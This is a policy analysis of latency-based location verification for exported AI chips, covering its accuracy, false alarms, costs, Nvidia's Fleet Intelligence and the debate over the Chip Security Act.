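Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. It follows the connections that network companies have agreed on, so it may cross several countries to reach a neighboring one. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that passes through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It travels 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart.

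Their most extreme example is a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai, which takes 356 milliseconds on average. A round trip between Seoul and Bratislava takes 349, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. In 356 milliseconds, light could travel 35,600 km through fiber and back, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. These are averages, and the shortest times would be lower. But light needs less than 9 milliseconds for the round trip between Seoul and Shanghai, so the path must be very indirect or very congested.

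An operator near Kuala Lumpur could have the same problem. If its internet provider and the landmark's provider exchange traffic in Hong Kong, every message to the landmark in Singapore travels about 5,100 km, and the round trip takes at least 51 milliseconds. The verifier would measure roughly the same time every day, so repeating the check wouldn't help. The IAPS outline advises placing landmarks in data centers that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, and avoiding data centers that route traffic over their own private networks.

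Brass and Aarne experimented with real landmark times and concluded that honest chips would probably fail a test based on the speed of light in a vacuum quite often, perhaps more than half the time. This is their impression from a moderate amount of testing, and the rate must depend heavily on where the landmarks are. The estimated failure rate is still higher than the error rate of any database in the IP geolocation studies.

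Calibration would reduce these failures. In the method that the IAPS outline recommends, landmarks at known positions time messages to each other to learn how far a signal usually travels in a given time. They then draw a curve that lies above about 95 percent of the observed distances. In that region, a reply in 6 milliseconds might mean the chip is at most 350 km away, well below the physical limit of 600 km. But the curve describes ordinary connections, and about 5 percent of the landmarks' own measurements lie beyond it. A calibrated limit is useful for spotting chips that deserve a closer look, but the physical limit is safer for proving that a chip is outside China.

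The accuracy figures for timing come from calibrated methods. The outline cites an experiment that located machines in Europe to within 100 km, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500, and a similar result in the United States with 450. Brass and Aarne cite a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful. A smuggling case depends on the worst estimates, and the median doesn't show how large those errors are. Europe and the United States also have dense networks, so the same methods may be less accurate in Southeast Asia.

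An estimate of the chip's position is easier to manipulate than an upper limit on its distance from the verifier. Brass and Aarne cite experiments from 2010 in which added delays moved an estimated position by up to 1,000 km and went undetected 74 percent of the time. Delays can shift an estimate because it assumes that a longer time means a longer distance. They can't help a chip in a forbidden country pass a test that checks only whether its fastest reply arrived within a time limit.

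### What a fast answer and a slow one are worth

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip hasn't been moved to China, because a rack there can't produce one if the chip's key is safe. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip has been moved, since a rack that has never left Malaysia may well produce one. With an IP lookup, passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a smuggler can easily pass by using a tunnel.

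Suppose again that 1,000 clusters are where their licenses say and 10 are in China. All 10 answer too slowly, and the share of the other 1,000 that also do depends on how well the verifier has placed its landmarks. The first percentage below follows Brass and Aarne's impression, and the rest are illustrative.

| Honest clusters that answer too slowly | Clusters flagged | Smuggled share of those flagged |
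|---|---|---|
| 50% | 510 | 2% |
| 5% | 60 | 17% |
| 1% | 20 | 50% |

No smuggled clusters pass in any row. If one of the 10 smuggled clusters found a way to pass, it would be one of 951 passing clusters in the middle row, or 0.1 percent. By comparison, 0.8 percent of the clusters that passed the IP lookup were smuggled.

AI Frontiers suggests that an unusually wide range of possible locations could itself be grounds for suspicion. This test works only where honest chips normally answer fast. In the first row of the table, a slow answer barely doubles the odds that a cluster is in China, and an inspector sent to 510 sites would find nothing at 500 of them. The verifier should first look for an innocent explanation, such as a detour through Hong Kong, and add a landmark on the operator's own provider.

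A change in a chip's response time can be more informative than the response time itself. Brass and Aarne suggest recording how long a chip normally takes to answer and asking questions if that time suddenly changes. A cluster that has answered in 51 milliseconds for a year and now takes 80 may have moved, or its network provider may have changed routes. If the provider is responsible, its other customers should show the same jump, which the verifier can check.

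### Borders, silence and stolen keys

Timing is least useful near a border. Gdansk and Kaliningrad are about 100 km apart, which adds 1 millisecond to a round trip in fiber. To rule out Kaliningrad, a verifier with a landmark in Gdansk must get a reply in less than 1 millisecond, or less than 0.67 milliseconds if it assumes the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Slow replies from some of the VPN exits that Singh and colleagues tested suggest that this is hard to guarantee even within one city.

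The IAPS outline recommends more landmarks near such borders, with particularly dense coverage in Taiwan and South Korea. A landmark in the same building as the chips, cabled directly to the operator's network, could get replies in a small fraction of a millisecond. The outline also suggests adding authenticated satellite positions at border sites, but that would bring back the problems of antennas and trusted clocks.

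A chip without power can't answer, so a verifier can only set a deadline. If a license requires an answer every 30 days, a smuggler has up to a month after the last answer before anyone notices, which is plenty of time to fly a rack to China. A daily requirement would shorten that head start at almost no extra cost, but power cuts and maintenance would cause more false alarms. Honest operators may also block the check by accident, because firewalls normally reject unexpected messages from outside. They would have to let the landmarks' messages through.

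The distance limit is valid only if nobody has copied the chip's key, because anyone with a copy can answer in the chip's place. The verifier also has to protect its landmarks, since a compromised one could report false times. The speed in the formula must be at least as high as that of the operator's fastest connection, and only the speed of light in a vacuum guarantees this.

The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose would not need a stored key, but a register of exported chips would contain many more chips than they tested. If the fingerprints of two chips of the same model matched once in every 10,000 comparisons, each chip in a register of 100,000 would have about ten lookalikes. A smuggler would still need one that matched a particular missing chip, so a few lookalikes would not make the method useless. It would have to be tested on thousands of chips, of different ages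 and at different temperatures, before a regulator could rely on it.

If fingerprinting a chip takes longer than a few milliseconds, the landmark has to identify the chip first and time it afterwards, as it does with signatures. The verifier then needs some other way of knowing that the same machine responded both times.

### What it would cost and who would run it

Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They thought a few dozen landmark servers would cover the world. Several would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from most restricted countries. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need about one per major city or subregion. They estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to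 $6,500 a year to run, but called these numbers extremely tentative. At those rates, fifty servers would cost at most $325,000 a year to run.

Later estimates are much higher. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. This agrees with Avellar and Grunewald's range of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They add less than $1 million for writing the firmware. Spread over a million chips, the highest figure comes to $12.50 per chip per year. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts federal spending under the leading bill at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That excludes the costs to chip makers and their customers.

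CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial." It expects location checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It suggests following up the leads with physical inspections, which it expects to cost more than timing as the number of chips grows. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention and limit the checks' value.

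Avellar and Grunewald would have the chip makers set up the landmarks, with BIS asking exporters or end users to start a check from time to time. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the system instead, to avoid conflicts of interest. This seems better, because a chip maker earns money from the customers whose chips fail the check. CSET also wants one body to know each chip's intended location, even after the chip has changed hands several times. Companies could choose their own verification method at first, and BIS could impose one after a trial period.

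By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law, and Nvidia had begun to require its own check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent it needed agreed to put it into the annual defense package, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland. On November 30, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States must use its free software, Fleet Intelligence. Operators install a program that sends readings from their servers to an Nvidia cloud service. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 accelerators and that Nvidia will keep checking customer sites in person. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio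 per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the cryptographic hardware check covers Nvidia's two newest generations but not the older Hopper chips, and that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or how it checks location during audits. It probably uses timing, since an Nvidia official earlier described a location feature that measures delays to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for operators that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

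### The case against tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the opposite in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster has an obvious interest in the story, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it easier to believe. Engineers had already built a rudimentary timing check for Nvidia's H100 chips.

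It is fairer to criticize timing checks as untested. Nobody seems to have published results from one on thousands of accelerators in working data centers, and Brass and Aarne's experiments suggest that the number of false alarms could be large. A trial at a few dozen honest sites in Malaysia and Singapore would answer much of the question by showing how many chips can reply fast enough and how many landmarks the check needs.

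Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in opaque, many-layered data centers. A timing check works without knowledge of those layers, as long as the chip can reply. The article's stronger point is that location means little without context, since an accelerator in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Solving this remote-access problem requires checks on users, but BIS also restricts where the hardware itself may go.

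The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the act could make the chips themselves less secure. It compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the Clinton administration promoted and almost nobody adopted. China's cyberspace regulator has also questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. In a fact sheet, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the act explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that the act may not be read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch. That would not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

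The security risk from timing alone looks small. A chip answers short messages from a list of known servers, and the verifier learns little more than that the chip is running and roughly how far away it is. Timing is much less precise than Apple's Find My, to which El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares it. Find My puts a phone on a street map, while timing might show only that a rack is within 600 km of Singapore. A region lock, which would slow or stop a chip that failed a location check, would be more dangerous. The IAPS outline proposes that chips could work this way, but only once the system has proved accurate and secure. At the false alarm rates Brass and Aarne fear, such a lock would cripple data centers that follow the rules.

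Another objection is commercial. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, says a tracking requirement could backfire if the goal is to preserve American leadership in AI. Foreign buyers might prefer a supplier whose chips aren't tracked. How many would switch depends on how good the alternatives are, and some customers may welcome tracking. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia, complained to Martin that honest buyers there now face a new layer of compliance. He also said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

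Supporters concede that determined operators may evade timing checks, but defend the checks as a deterrent. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that timing is a cheap and powerful deterrent, particularly for large data centers, where a smuggler would have to falsify the locations of thousands of chips. That argument works if each chip takes separate effort, such as extracting its key. But thousands of chips often share the same network connection, and the argument is weaker if one change to the network affects them all.

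Some critics think the act asks for too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Timing is also only one of several mechanisms the department may choose, so it could satisfy the law without timing any chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier text, lists the others as periodic audits at the customer's site, certifications by American companies that control the chips, and any other mechanism the department approves. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a "periodic" audit need not be a surprise, so an operator could prepare for it.

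The act would also leave BIS unable to switch off a chip that was found in China. Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting. A chip without a valid license could then be prevented from working, which is the kind of control that Nvidia and its allies have campaigned against.
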